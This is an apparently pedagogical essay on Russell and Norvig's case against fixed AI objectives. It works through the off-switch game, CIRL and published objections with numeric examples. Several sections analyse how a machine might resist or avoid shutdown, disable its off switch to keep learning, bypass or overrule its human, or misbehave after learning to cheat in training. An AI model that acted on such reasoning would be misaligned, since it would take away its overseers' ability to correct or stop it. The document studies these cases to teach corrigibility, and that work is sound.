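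Chapter 3, on how AI might progress, has dated the most. Russell wrote it when language understanding was among the breakthroughs AI still needed, and as late as February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council that nobody could really have a conversation with a digital assistant. The 2023 reissue has an afterword on later developments.

### Goals that a network acquires in training

Everything so far assumes that designers decide a machine's objective, or at least how uncertain the machine is about it, but they may not when the machine is a trained neural network. Suppose a network takes over from Ruth and gets a reward whenever it brings Colin a dinner he likes. In all the shops it trains in, the dishes Colin likes happen to come in red boxes. The network could learn to fetch red boxes, and nobody would know until a shop changed its packaging. AI safety researchers call this the inner alignment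 problem, in which training with the right reward can still produce the wrong goal.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell points out that two of the most popular kinds of reinforcement learning produce agents with no representation of their objective. The reward exists only in the training process, so the finished agent can't assess whether it was the right one. Russell offers this as a criticism of the standard model, but it also raises a difficulty for his own, because designers can't easily make an agent uncertain about an objective it doesn't represent.

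The worry also has some empirical support. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This result doesn't show what goals the models have, if any, but it suggests that training can teach more than the designers meant to reward.

Russell's defenders can reply that an assistance game describes what a machine should do and was not meant as a way to train one. Without a description of this kind, engineers couldn't say that fetching red boxes is wrong. Russell says that turning the principles into actual systems will take a lot more work, and he leaves open whether a machine needs an explicit model of people's preferences.

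This is a fair reply, but it involves a large concession. The theorems apply to a machine that solves the game, and engineers know only that a trained network did well on its training examples. The objection therefore refutes any claim that uncertainty alone would keep people in control, but it does not refute the case against fixed objectives. A course that omits the objection will give students a false idea of how much Russell has solved, especially since nearly all the AI systems they use are trained networks.

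### Whether preferences are the right target

Philosophers have a different complaint, which would apply even if engineers could give a network any goal they liked. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things a machine might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict. Colin may prefer the hot curry because he doesn't know it will make him ill, or he may prefer that his neighbor go hungry. Gabriel argues that, since people disagree deeply about values, the task is to find principles for AI that they can still accept as fair.

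Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They doubt that preferences capture what people value, partly because some values are too different to put on one scale. A person choosing between careers in music and medicine may have no settled ranking for a machine to discover. They also argue that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility. They propose replacing preferences with standards that suit the machine's social role and that the people affected could agree on. A machine that plans hospital meals would then follow the norms for a good dietitian, whether or not Colin wants extra salt.

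The best reply starts from Russell's broad use of the word "preferences", which in *Human Compatible* covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. That includes the welfare of others and presumably Colin's wish not to be ill. The machine should learn what Colin would want on the whole, not just what he orders. A defender can add that the structure of an assistance game doesn't depend on preferences, since the machine could just as well be unsure about the standards for a good dietitian.

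In the interview Russell also argues against building machines to follow an objective moral truth. He doubts that there is one, and sees no reason why it would favor humans if there were. But this argument doesn't apply to Gabriel, who seeks fair agreement rather than a moral truth.

The broad definition answers much of the objection when only one person is involved, although it can't supply a ranking where that person has none. It helps much less with several people, because somebody still has to decide how to weigh Colin's preferences against his neighbor's, and a machine can't learn how to make that decision by watching either of them. Russell's chapter on the subject ends without a settled answer, so a philosophy class could reasonably begin there.

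### Two accounts of the same edition

Russell and Norvig make the argument together in chapter 1, but they describe the change differently. Russell had sent the fourth edition to the publisher the day before 80,000 Hours interviewed him. In the interview, he singled out the change of rejecting the standard model, and he hoped to fill the gap between that and the technical chapters over the next few years. He told the Carnegie Council that his main concern was that people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a technology "we have no idea how to control".

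Norvig was asked the same year which parts of the book had changed most. In *Peter Norvig, Google’s Director of Research*, an episode of Gradient Dissent, a podcast for people who build machine learning systems, he named deep learning, the philosophy chapter and practical issues such as privacy, security and fairness. He did not mention the new view of objectives. He said the old philosophy chapter was mostly about topics like the Chinese room, John Searle's argument that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them. The new one covered unfairness and autonomous weapons, which he called "much more important issues". Norvig was also unimpressed by the idea of a singularity, a moment when progress outpaces people. He argued that an exponential curve makes the present look special on ordinary graph paper but is a straight line on logarithmic paper.

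A year later, in an October 2021 interview with Stanford, Norvig came much closer to the argument in chapter 1. He described AI as optimization and said the interesting questions used to be about which algorithm optimizes best. Now that good algorithms are available, he said, the more pressing questions are what to optimize, whose interests that serves and who gets left out.

Norvig and Russell both think that choosing the objective is the hard part. For Norvig, a bad choice means a system serves some people poorly, while for Russell it could mean people lose control for good. Some of the difference may come from the podcasts they were speaking on, since one was for engineers and the other was about the world's most pressing problems. The interviews are from 2020 and 2021, and either man may put it differently today.

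### Teaching the choice of objectives by itself

An instructor who doubts the fears about control, or doesn't want to spend a lecture on them, can still teach Norvig's half of the case. Norvig observes that teachers usually give students a dataset and a ready-made objective, so students think their job is to maximize it. Professionals have to work out the objective themselves. The obvious exercise is to give students a problem without an objective.

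Suppose a city wants software to decide where to station its ambulances. Four fifths of the calls come from the center and one fifth from the outskirts. One plan reaches the center in 4 minutes and the outskirts in 14, for an average of 6.0 minutes. Another takes 7 and 9 minutes, for an average of 7.4. Students who minimize the average will choose the first plan, and those who prioritize the worst-served district will choose the second. Both groups have done the mathematics correctly. The instructor can then ask what the software should do if nobody has told it which plan the city prefers. Most classes will conclude that it should ask, without the instructor having to bring up the gorilla problem.

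In an even simpler example from Russell, airlines ask their frequent flyers whether they prefer a window or an aisle seat because the booking system has no record of their preference. He also told 80,000 Hours that researchers who build robots to work with people had independently arrived at similar ideas, because such a robot has to work out what a person is trying to do before it can help or get out of the way. A class can then move on to assistance games as a method for building helpful products, without covering the chess program, the gorillas or the off switch.

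This version has two drawbacks. The simplest assistance game has only one person in it, so it can't be used to answer Norvig's question about whose interests count. Students will also need the ethics section of the textbook or chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* for that. They may also conclude that an unhappy customer is the worst result of a wrong objective.

An examiner can therefore check which version a course has taught by asking why the ambulance software should not have a fixed objective. A student who answers that the designers might leave the outskirts out of the objective has understood the case for uncertainty. Only a student who adds that a much more capable system might stop the designers from correcting it has learned the safety framing.

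## Working the example in which the robot defers to a person

In section 16.7 of the textbook, the off-switch game is about a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet, who is busy. Robbie can book the room at once or propose it to Harriet first, and she can then approve the booking or switch Robbie off. If she switches Robbie off, nothing is booked and the outcome counts as 0. Working the example takes about ten minutes on a blackboard, and most of the published objections involve changing one number or assumption in it.

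### Two integrals

Let u be the utility of the room to Harriet, which is positive if she would be glad of it and negative if she would resent the bill. Harriet knows u, but Robbie has only a prior, P(u), for how likely each value is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses the usual device for games of this kind, in which chance picks u from the prior and reveals it to Harriet alone. The expected utilities of Robbie's two options are then:

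- acting: ∫ u·P(u) du, taken over all u
- deferring: ∫ u·P(u) du, taken over positive u only

The two integrals are identical above zero, because Harriet approves every good booking. Below zero, only the integral for acting includes losses, because Harriet stops every bad booking when the robot defers. Deferring is therefore worth at least as much as acting, and the difference is the harm that Harriet would prevent.

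In Russell's numbers, u is spread evenly from −40 to +60. Acting is worth the midpoint, 10. Harriet approves 60 percent of the time, and the rooms she approves are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Deferring is worth 8 more than acting because Harriet rejects the other 40 percent of rooms, which are worth −20 on average (0.4 × 20 = 8). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also let the robot switch itself off for a certain 0, but acting is worth more than that here, so the option doesn't help.

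Robbie defers because deferring has the higher average value, not because a rule requires it to obey. Anything that changes the averages can therefore change the decision.

### Changing the numbers

The simplest change is to add a penalty for interrupting Harriet. If the penalty is 3, deferring is worth 15 and Robbie still asks. If it is more than 8, Robbie books the room without asking, though it is as uncertain as before.

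Harriet can also make mistakes. In his early slides, *AI*, Russell states flatly that the human will switch the robot off only if that leads to better outcomes. If she instead gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. This exceeds the 10 from simply booking only while e is below 8/26, about 0.31. At e = 0.5 her answer is random and deferring is worth 5, half as much as booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch pressed at random to lightning, which also turns a robot off but gives no information about what anyone wants.

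For any prior that favors acting, let G be the expected benefit from good outcomes and B the expected harm from bad ones. If Harriet is reliable, deferring to her has an expected value B higher than acting without asking. If she sometimes errs, Robbie still defers as long as her probability of error is no more than B/(G + B).

| Range of u | Acting | Deferring | Gain | Tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
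| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −5 to +95 | 45 | 45.125 | 0.125 | 0.3% |
| +10 to +60 | 35 | 35 | 0 | none |

The first three ranges are equally wide, so Robbie is equally unsure of the exact value of u in each. The gain shrinks because less of the range lies below zero. By the third row, Harriet has to be right 997 times in a thousand to be worth consulting, even if asking her is free.

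Assuming a constant error rate slightly underrates Harriet, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means a more careless person. With β = 10, Harriet misjudges a room worth 10 about 27 percent of the time and a room worth 40 about 2 percent of the time. Over the original range she errs in about 14 percent of cases, which lowers the expected value by 1.5, compared with 3.6 if the error rate were a constant 14 percent.

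For a bell-shaped prior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive the gain from deferring as σ²s − |μ|c, where s is the average rate at which Harriet's chance of approving rises with u, and c is the chance that she overrules Robbie's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is the expected loss if she overruled him just as often but without regard to u. The second term is larger in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

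### The claim in chapter 1

In chapter 1, Russell and Norvig summarize this result by saying that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective, but both the "if" and the "only if" are too strong.

The last row of the table refutes the "if". Robbie doesn't know whether the room is worth 10 or 60 to Harriet, but it gains nothing by asking because she will approve the booking either way. With a prior from −60 to −10, deferring is far better than booking, but no better than Robbie switching itself off. Deferring produces a gain only when Robbie thinks the booking could turn out either good or bad for Harriet, which is the condition in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem. Russell and Norvig are more careful in section 16.7 than in chapter 1. In the later section, they write that acting and deferring tie only when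 Robbie is certain that Harriet likes the action, which is not the same as being certain of her objective.

The "only if" fails because a designer can reward a machine for being switched off, and such a machine needs no uncertainty to defer. But this is a poor design. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents with stable, transitive preferences. Such an agent reliably prevents anyone from pressing its off button if it prefers what happens when the button is not pressed, and presses the button itself if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. A reward large enough to make Robbie prefer being switched off would therefore make it switch itself off.

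A footnote to the original paper gives a less artificial counterexample. Suppose Robbie knows exactly what Harriet likes, including that she likes quiet, but only Harriet knows that the hotel is next to a building site. Robbie is certain of her objective but should still ask. The integrals are the same as before because they don't depend on why u is uncertain.

If asking is free and Harriet never errs, Robbie gains by deferring exactly when it assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. Unless these conditions are stated, students who read only chapter 1 will mistake a result about one small game for a general law about machines.

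### Obeying people who make mistakes

If Harriet is often wrong, it's not obvious that Robbie should do as she says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives an order at every step and a robot that may follow it or do something else, while learning from the orders what the person wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that works out what the person wants does better than one that always obeys. As it learns more, it obeys less, and eventually it follows only the correct orders.

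They think a robot should sometimes disobey. For example, a car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child accidentally turns on manual driving.

But this robot needs a good model of the person. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions, in which the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did well. A designer who is unsure what Harriet cares about should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving out relevant ones.

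Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if it had been the only order it received. A robot with a good model would nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing a feature and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

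### When the prior is wrong

All the figures in the table are calculated from Robbie's prior, not Harriet's true preferences. If the room is really worth −30 to her but Robbie's prior runs from +10 to +60, Robbie expects no benefit from asking. Even if she shouts "no", a Robbie that allows for occasional human mistakes will interpret the "no" as a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds several small games around an error of this kind. In the first, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it scores the bad outcome as +54 and takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The sign error and the bad outcome occur together in 5 percent of games. Averaged over all games, the resulting loss is 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can gain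 from the other 95 percent.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help by itself, because the faulty robot treats it as more evidence and still calculates that carrying on is better. If the robot is wired to obey the instruction, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the order, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can, and the losses then return.

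Carey concludes that the theorem is no substitute for a working shutdown button, and would rather depend on one small, verified piece of code than on a flawless prior. Adam Gleave, introducing Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), answers that any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly. He adds that, as far as he knows, the inventors of the off-switch game never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This is fair to the inventors, but people want an off switch mainly in case somebody has made such an implementation mistake.

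A prior can also lead the robot to the wrong action even when it gives the person's true goal some probability. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac describe a person and a robot who are building one of two shapes from blocks. The person's shape requires her next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts with a 30 percent belief in her shape. When she puts a block at the side, the robot counts this as two-to-one evidence for her shape and raises its belief to 46 percent. That is still below half, so the robot completes the wrong shape, and no other move of hers would have prevented this.

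Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is for Robbie to treat her move as a deliberate signal. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made this clear by building upward, so Robbie can rule that shape out when she puts a block at the side. They prove that this works in one step for a class of games in which different goals lead people to choose different actions. This approach makes Robbie easier to correct, but it doesn't help with goals that the prior leaves out.

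### More than one decision

The hotel game ends after one booking, so Robbie loses only that booking by being off. Freedman and Gleave describe a similar game with two possible actions that runs for 100 rounds. When the person rejects the first action and tells the robot to shut down, the robot correctly infers that this action was bad. But it still has 99 rounds to learn about the other one, so it does better by staying on.

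They repair this by giving the person a third reply, "wait". If she chooses "off" when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that it has nothing useful left to try. Over many rounds, though, its plans become long and hard for her to judge, so she makes more mistakes. Breaking the plans into small steps makes them easier to judge, but then the robot has to ask far more often, and few people want an assistant that asks permission for actions as small as picking up a mug. Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured by how these robots fail. The robots usually pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to go ahead with what the person has just rejected.

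#### The "fully updated deference" argument

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another limitation of their own game. In it, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, from MIRI, turns this into an objection to the whole approach. A blog post, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), explains the objection with a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer reaches for the off switch, so the machine concludes that blue is wrong. Guessing between the other two would give it half of the achievable utility on average. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want, which is better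 than guessing if they achieve more than half of that utility by the machine's standards. So far this is the off-switch argument, but the machine can do better still by refusing to shut down, finding out which of the two people want, and making that. A sufficiently intelligent machine would foresee this and resist from the start.

The blog's author put the argument to Russell and published his replies, along with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell said that the machine ends up certain of something terrible only if its designers gave zero probability to everything else. If the prior misses the truth by 0.1 percent, he said, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. He added that resisting to keep observing makes sense only if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

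Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any rule people currently know how to write would settle on something far from what they value. He also thinks that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that does the right thing rather than one that lets people switch it off.

The blog's author thought the disagreement depended on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. That seems right. If the prior includes what people really want, nobody needs to stop a machine that has learned everything. If it doesn't, the machine is Carey's faulty robot with more data. The theorem doesn't show which case is more likely, because it takes the prior as given.

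### Hearing "no" and booking anyway

The philosopher Sven Neth challenges the guarantee on different grounds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). He starts from the idea that a robot learns by deferring, and that learning leads to better decisions. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, provided that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly.

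Real machines may not meet these conditions. Designers might want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine sometimes prefers to avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so real machines will approximate it. Neth argues that a machine with any doubt about its own updating can be right to refuse free information.

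Neth's other objection applies even if all Good's conditions hold. In the second row of the table, where u runs from −10 to +90, suppose Harriet's answer is misleading 2 percent of the time, perhaps because she mishears the question or doesn't want to admit what she likes. Deferring is then worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking outright. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is still worth 40, but only because Robbie would book the room whatever she said. Learning from Harriet is therefore different from deferring to her, although the two look the same in the original game. Robbie stops deferring at the same error rate at which it would start to overrule her.

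Neth agrees that Robbie is right to overrule her if its prior is reasonable, since it then has good reason to think she misspoke. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers would no longer have to specify the right objective, and now they have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard. The stakes may also be higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange, which a sufficiently confident Robbie would carry out without asking.

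Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants provably beneficial machines. They can prove a lot if they make strong assumptions, but the machines that meet those assumptions may never exist. Weaker assumptions would cover the machines they are likely to get, but then they can prove very little. This refutes the claim that such machines always defer, but it is weaker evidence about how often they would refuse. Neth thinks the chance of refusal is substantial because people send misleading signals all the time, but the 1.2 percent threshold comes from a confident prior. With Russell's original numbers, Harriet can be wrong three times in ten before the robot stops deferring to her.

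### When the robot knows something too

In the original game Harriet knows everything that Robbie knows. Russell himself helped to show what happens without that assumption. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the co-authors, give the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

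| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person must decide from her version alone. Her best policy is to approve on 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore does best by sometimes bypassing her, even though neither of them is irrational or mistaken about the objective.

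Students will ask why the assistant doesn't just tell her which code it has. If it could, she would run the code only when it matched her version, the average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove this in general: an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed never needs to bypass a rational person. But they also found games where giving the person more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, made the assistant defer less often. More information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but achieving that payoff may require the assistant to defer less.

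On AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said that building a current system as the solution to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for systems capable of posing that risk. He thought the theory could still guide research. The objections have since clarified the result's conditions without overturning it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three of these conditions: the machine's uncertainty must be well calibrated, the person's interventions must be informative, and the machine must have no better way to get the same information.

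### An Amsterdam lecture on three approaches

*The Off-Switch Problem*, a University of Amsterdam lecture by Nalisnick, compares the off-switch game with two other treatments of the problem. It begins by describing three steps: the machine makes a decision, a person decides whether to press the switch, and the machine then decides whether to comply. Traditional technology, such as a toaster, has no third step because it can't decide whether to comply.

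The first approach is utility indifference, which Nate Soares and colleagues examined in 2015. The designer gives the machine a separate reward for shutting down when someone presses a switch, and adds a correction so that the press doesn't change the machine's expected total. Suppose the expected total is 40 if nobody presses the switch, and the reward for shutting down is 5. The correction is then 35, so the expected total is 40 either way, and the machine chooses its first action as if nobody could press the switch. Once somebody has pressed it, the machine gets the 35 whatever it does, so it shuts down to get the other 5.

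Nalisnick notes two weaknesses in the method. A vigilant person has to inspect the first decision, and people may want a machine that takes the possibility of shutdown into account. Carey found that a simple version of the method also fails if the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding the button, for example by using the button's parts for something else.

The next example is the off-switch game, in which Robbie, unlike an indifferent machine, learns something when Harriet reaches for the switch. Nalisnick warns that the result is sensitive to the balance between the machine's prior and the person's behavior, and that it may be hard to ensure that the machine does what it proposed. A lecturer who borrows the slides should correct the one that gives the gain from deferring as positive when the prior has shrunk to a single utility function and the person is rational. The gain in that case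 is zero, because the machine has nothing left to learn.

The last part uses definitions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). They concern what a machine would do if a person intervened, regardless of the machine's reasons. In Nalisnick's version, a machine is obedient if it shuts down when asked, and cautious if shutting down is never harmful. A person is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever it would be better. A machine is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person stays vigilant. It is "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever that would be better, given what the person can see.

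Every instructable machine is aligned, but the reverse is not true. A Robbie that ignored Harriet but always stopped at the right moment would be aligned without being obedient. Carey and Everitt prove that a machine playing an assistance game is shutdown aligned under certain conditions, including that the person never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the machine knows what she has observed. These definitions are a useful check on the hotel example because they separate obeying Harriet from stopping at the right moment, which Robbie does together when Harriet is infallible.

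Instructors with more time could add a method that the lecture leaves out, which is to build a machine that acts as if shutdown were certain not to happen. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this "ignorance". They could also use *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and gives the robot explicit moves for blocking or causing its own shutdown.

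### Likely mistakes and questions that expose them

Students can reproduce the 10 and the 18 without understanding why Robbie defers. The questions below test that understanding by changing the example.

| Mistake | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robbie asks because it is obedient. | With u from −40 to +60, a question costs Harriet 9. What does Robbie do? | It books the room, since 18 − 9 is less than 10. |
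| Any uncertainty is enough. | Robbie thinks the room is worth between 200 and 2,000 to Harriet. What does it gain by asking? | Nothing, because she would approve at any value in that range. |
| More uncertainty is always better. | Why not make Robbie completely unsure about every hotel in the city? | It would not know which one to propose. |
| Listening is the same as deferring. | With u from −10 to +90 and a 5% error rate, Harriet says no, but Robbie is free to choose. What does it do? | It books, because it still expects the room to be worth about 11. |
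| The theorem protects Harriet whatever Robbie believes. | Robbie is sure that Harriet loves sea views, but they make her ill. Will it ask? | It has no reason to, because the theorem uses Robbie's prior. |
| "No" and "off" mean the same thing. | Harriet dislikes the first of a hundred hotels. Should she switch Robbie off? | No, she should tell it to wait and propose another. |

Another mistake is to assume that the result already describes the assistants students use every day. An instructor can ask students where in a chatbot they would find P(u), since nobody wrote one into it. A student might answer that the chatbot must have a prior because it asks before booking, but this shows only that it behaves like Robbie, not that the theorem covers it.

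## Solving the paperclip and staple game

In the off-switch game, Harriet can only approve or refuse, but in the textbook's worked example of an assistance game she makes something, and Robbie can learn what she likes from what she makes. The example comes from the 2016 paper on CIRL. A class can solve it completely with a table, two simple equations and a few averages.

### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by eight items, which the paperclip game fills in as follows.

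| Symbol | Meaning | In the paperclip game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states the world can be in | how many paperclips and staples there are, and whose turn it is |
| A^H | the person's actions | make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples |
| A^R | the robot's actions | make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | the new items join the pile, with certainty |
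| Θ | the possible preferences, of which the true one, θ, is visible only to the person | any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | the reward, which is the same for both players and depends on θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | the prior over starting states and preferences, which both players know | an empty pile, with every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 1, so later rewards count in full |

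The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both want the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. The paperclip game has only two steps. Harriet makes her items, and then Robbie makes its own.

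Many researchers treat CIRL and assistance games as the same thing. On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell distinguished them, calling CIRL the simplest base case, with one robot and one person who already knows what she wants. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists extensions to people who act imperfectly, people who don't know their own preferences, and groups of people or robots.

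Inverse reinforcement learning also has a hidden θ, but it has only one player. It assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, which fixes Harriet's whole plan before the game begins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe it as the best reply to one particular Harriet, who never considers what Robbie will infer from her actions. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that if a person simply says what she wants, a robot limited to inverse reinforcement learning treats her speech as a demonstration of how to talk.

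### Payoffs and best replies

Adding up the value of everything the two players make gives nine possible totals.

| | Robbie makes 90 paperclips | Robbie makes 50 of each | Robbie makes 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet makes two paperclips | 92θ | 50 + 2θ | 90 − 88θ |
| Harriet makes one of each | 1 + 90θ | 51 | 91 − 90θ |
| Harriet makes two staples | 2 + 88θ | 52 − 2θ | 92 − 92θ |

If Robbie ignores Harriet, it makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples. The average value of θ is 0.5, so this option is worth 50 on average, while 90 items of either kind are worth 45. Harriet makes two of whichever item she prefers, which adds 1.5 on average and brings the pair's expected score to 51.5.

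Now Robbie watches, but Harriet still behaves as if she were alone. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. If Robbie sees two staples, θ must lie between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Robbie can't learn anything more after that, so it can act as if θ were 0.25, just as Ruth could buy dinner for an average Colin. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5, while 50 of each are worth only 50. The same reasoning applies to paperclips. Including the 1.5 from Harriet's own two items, the average rises to 67.5 + 1.5 = 69.0.

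Harriet can do better still if she thinks ahead. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, Robbie will make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she makes one of each, and Robbie assumes she acts as if alone, Robbie will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, the only value at which she would be willing to do that, and will make 50 of each, for a total of 51. Harriet loses 0.02 on her own two items but gains 4.1 on Robbie's.

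The three totals on the diagonal of the table determine the range of θ in which Harriet makes one of each. One of each beats two paperclips when 51 is more than 92θ, so θ must be below 51/92, or 0.554. It beats two staples when 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), so θ must be above 41/92, or 0.446. Harriet therefore makes one of each when θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and two of her favorite item when θ is outside that range.

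Robbie's replies also have to be best against this new plan.

| Harriet makes | Range of θ | Average θ | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 0 to 0.446 | 0.223 | 20.1 | 50 | **69.9** |
| one of each | 0.446 to 0.554 | 0.5 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| two paperclips | 0.554 to 1 | 0.777 | **69.9** | 50 | 20.1 |

Each reply in bold is the one Harriet was counting on, so neither player can gain by changing plans alone, which makes their plans an equilibrium. Robbie's replies are the same ones that plain inverse reinforcement learning would produce. Robbie now takes one of each to mean "somewhere near the middle" rather than "exactly in the middle", but all the extra reward comes from Harriet's change of plan.

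### What her signaling is worth

The improvement is largest at θ = 0.5, where the total rises from 46 to 51, and it shrinks steadily to zero at θ = 41/92 and θ = 51/92. Plotted against θ, the improvement forms a triangle 5 high and 10/92 wide, with an area of 25/92, or about 0.27. The equilibrium average is therefore 69.27.

| | Average total |
|---|---|
| Robbie ignores Harriet | 51.5 |
| Robbie watches, Harriet acts as if alone | 69.0 |
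| Equilibrium | 69.27 |
| Robbie knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Of the 17.77 gained between the first row and the third, 17.5, or more than 98 percent, comes from watching Harriet, and the rest comes from her deliberate signaling. Signaling could hardly have added more, because even a Robbie that could read her mind would score only 69.28. Lecturers tend to use the example to show that people should teach, and it does, but students who calculate the averages may reasonably ask whether such a small gain is worth the effort.

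One answer is to let Robbie make 60 of each item instead of 50. Harriet then makes one of each whenever θ is between 31/92 and 61/92, and her signaling adds 225/92, or about 2.4. In general, the signaling adds h²/92, where h is 45 less than the number of each item Robbie can make.

Harriet can also signal too much. Students often guess that she should divide the range into thirds and make one paperclip and one staple in the middle third. Robbie's replies stay the same, but the average falls to 68.1, which is lower than if she had ignored Robbie.

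Signaling mattered far more in a simulation from the 2016 paper. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid containing several areas of different value, then the robot had to find its own way from a random starting point. When the person acted as an expert, they went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. When the person planned the route to teach the robot, they also visited the other good area. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports the robot's average shortfall over 500 random sets of preferences, compared with a robot that knew the preferences. Teaching reduced the shortfall from 11.3 to 0.2 when preferences depended on three features of the map, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when they depended on ten.

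The teacher in this experiment was an algorithm that knew exactly how the robot would learn, so the figures show what teaching could achieve rather than how well people actually teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict, however, that experienced users will gradually come to give demonstrations of this kind. They also found that the robot learned best when it expected the person to be somewhat careless. A robot that expected perfect behavior could not distinguish between the many preferences that would lead to the same route.

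### Codes that don't match

The game has other equilibria besides the one above. Suppose Robbie takes two staples to mean "make 90 paperclips" and two paperclips to mean "make 90 staples". If Harriet knows this, she makes two of the item she likes less, loses a little on her own production, and gets what she wants from Robbie. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and the average payoff is 68.28, only about one below that of the best equilibrium.

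The players do badly when they use different codes. If Harriet follows the ordinary plan and Robbie reads it backwards, they average 24.8, less than half what they would get if Robbie ignored her. Hadfield-Menell warns in his thesis that a robot relying on one communication code can do arbitrarily badly with a person who uses a different one.

For this reason Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish between finding the best pair of plans and solving the game. The best pair is the one Harriet and Robbie could choose if they agreed on everything before Harriet learned θ, but a company that sells Robbie can program only Robbie, not Harriet.

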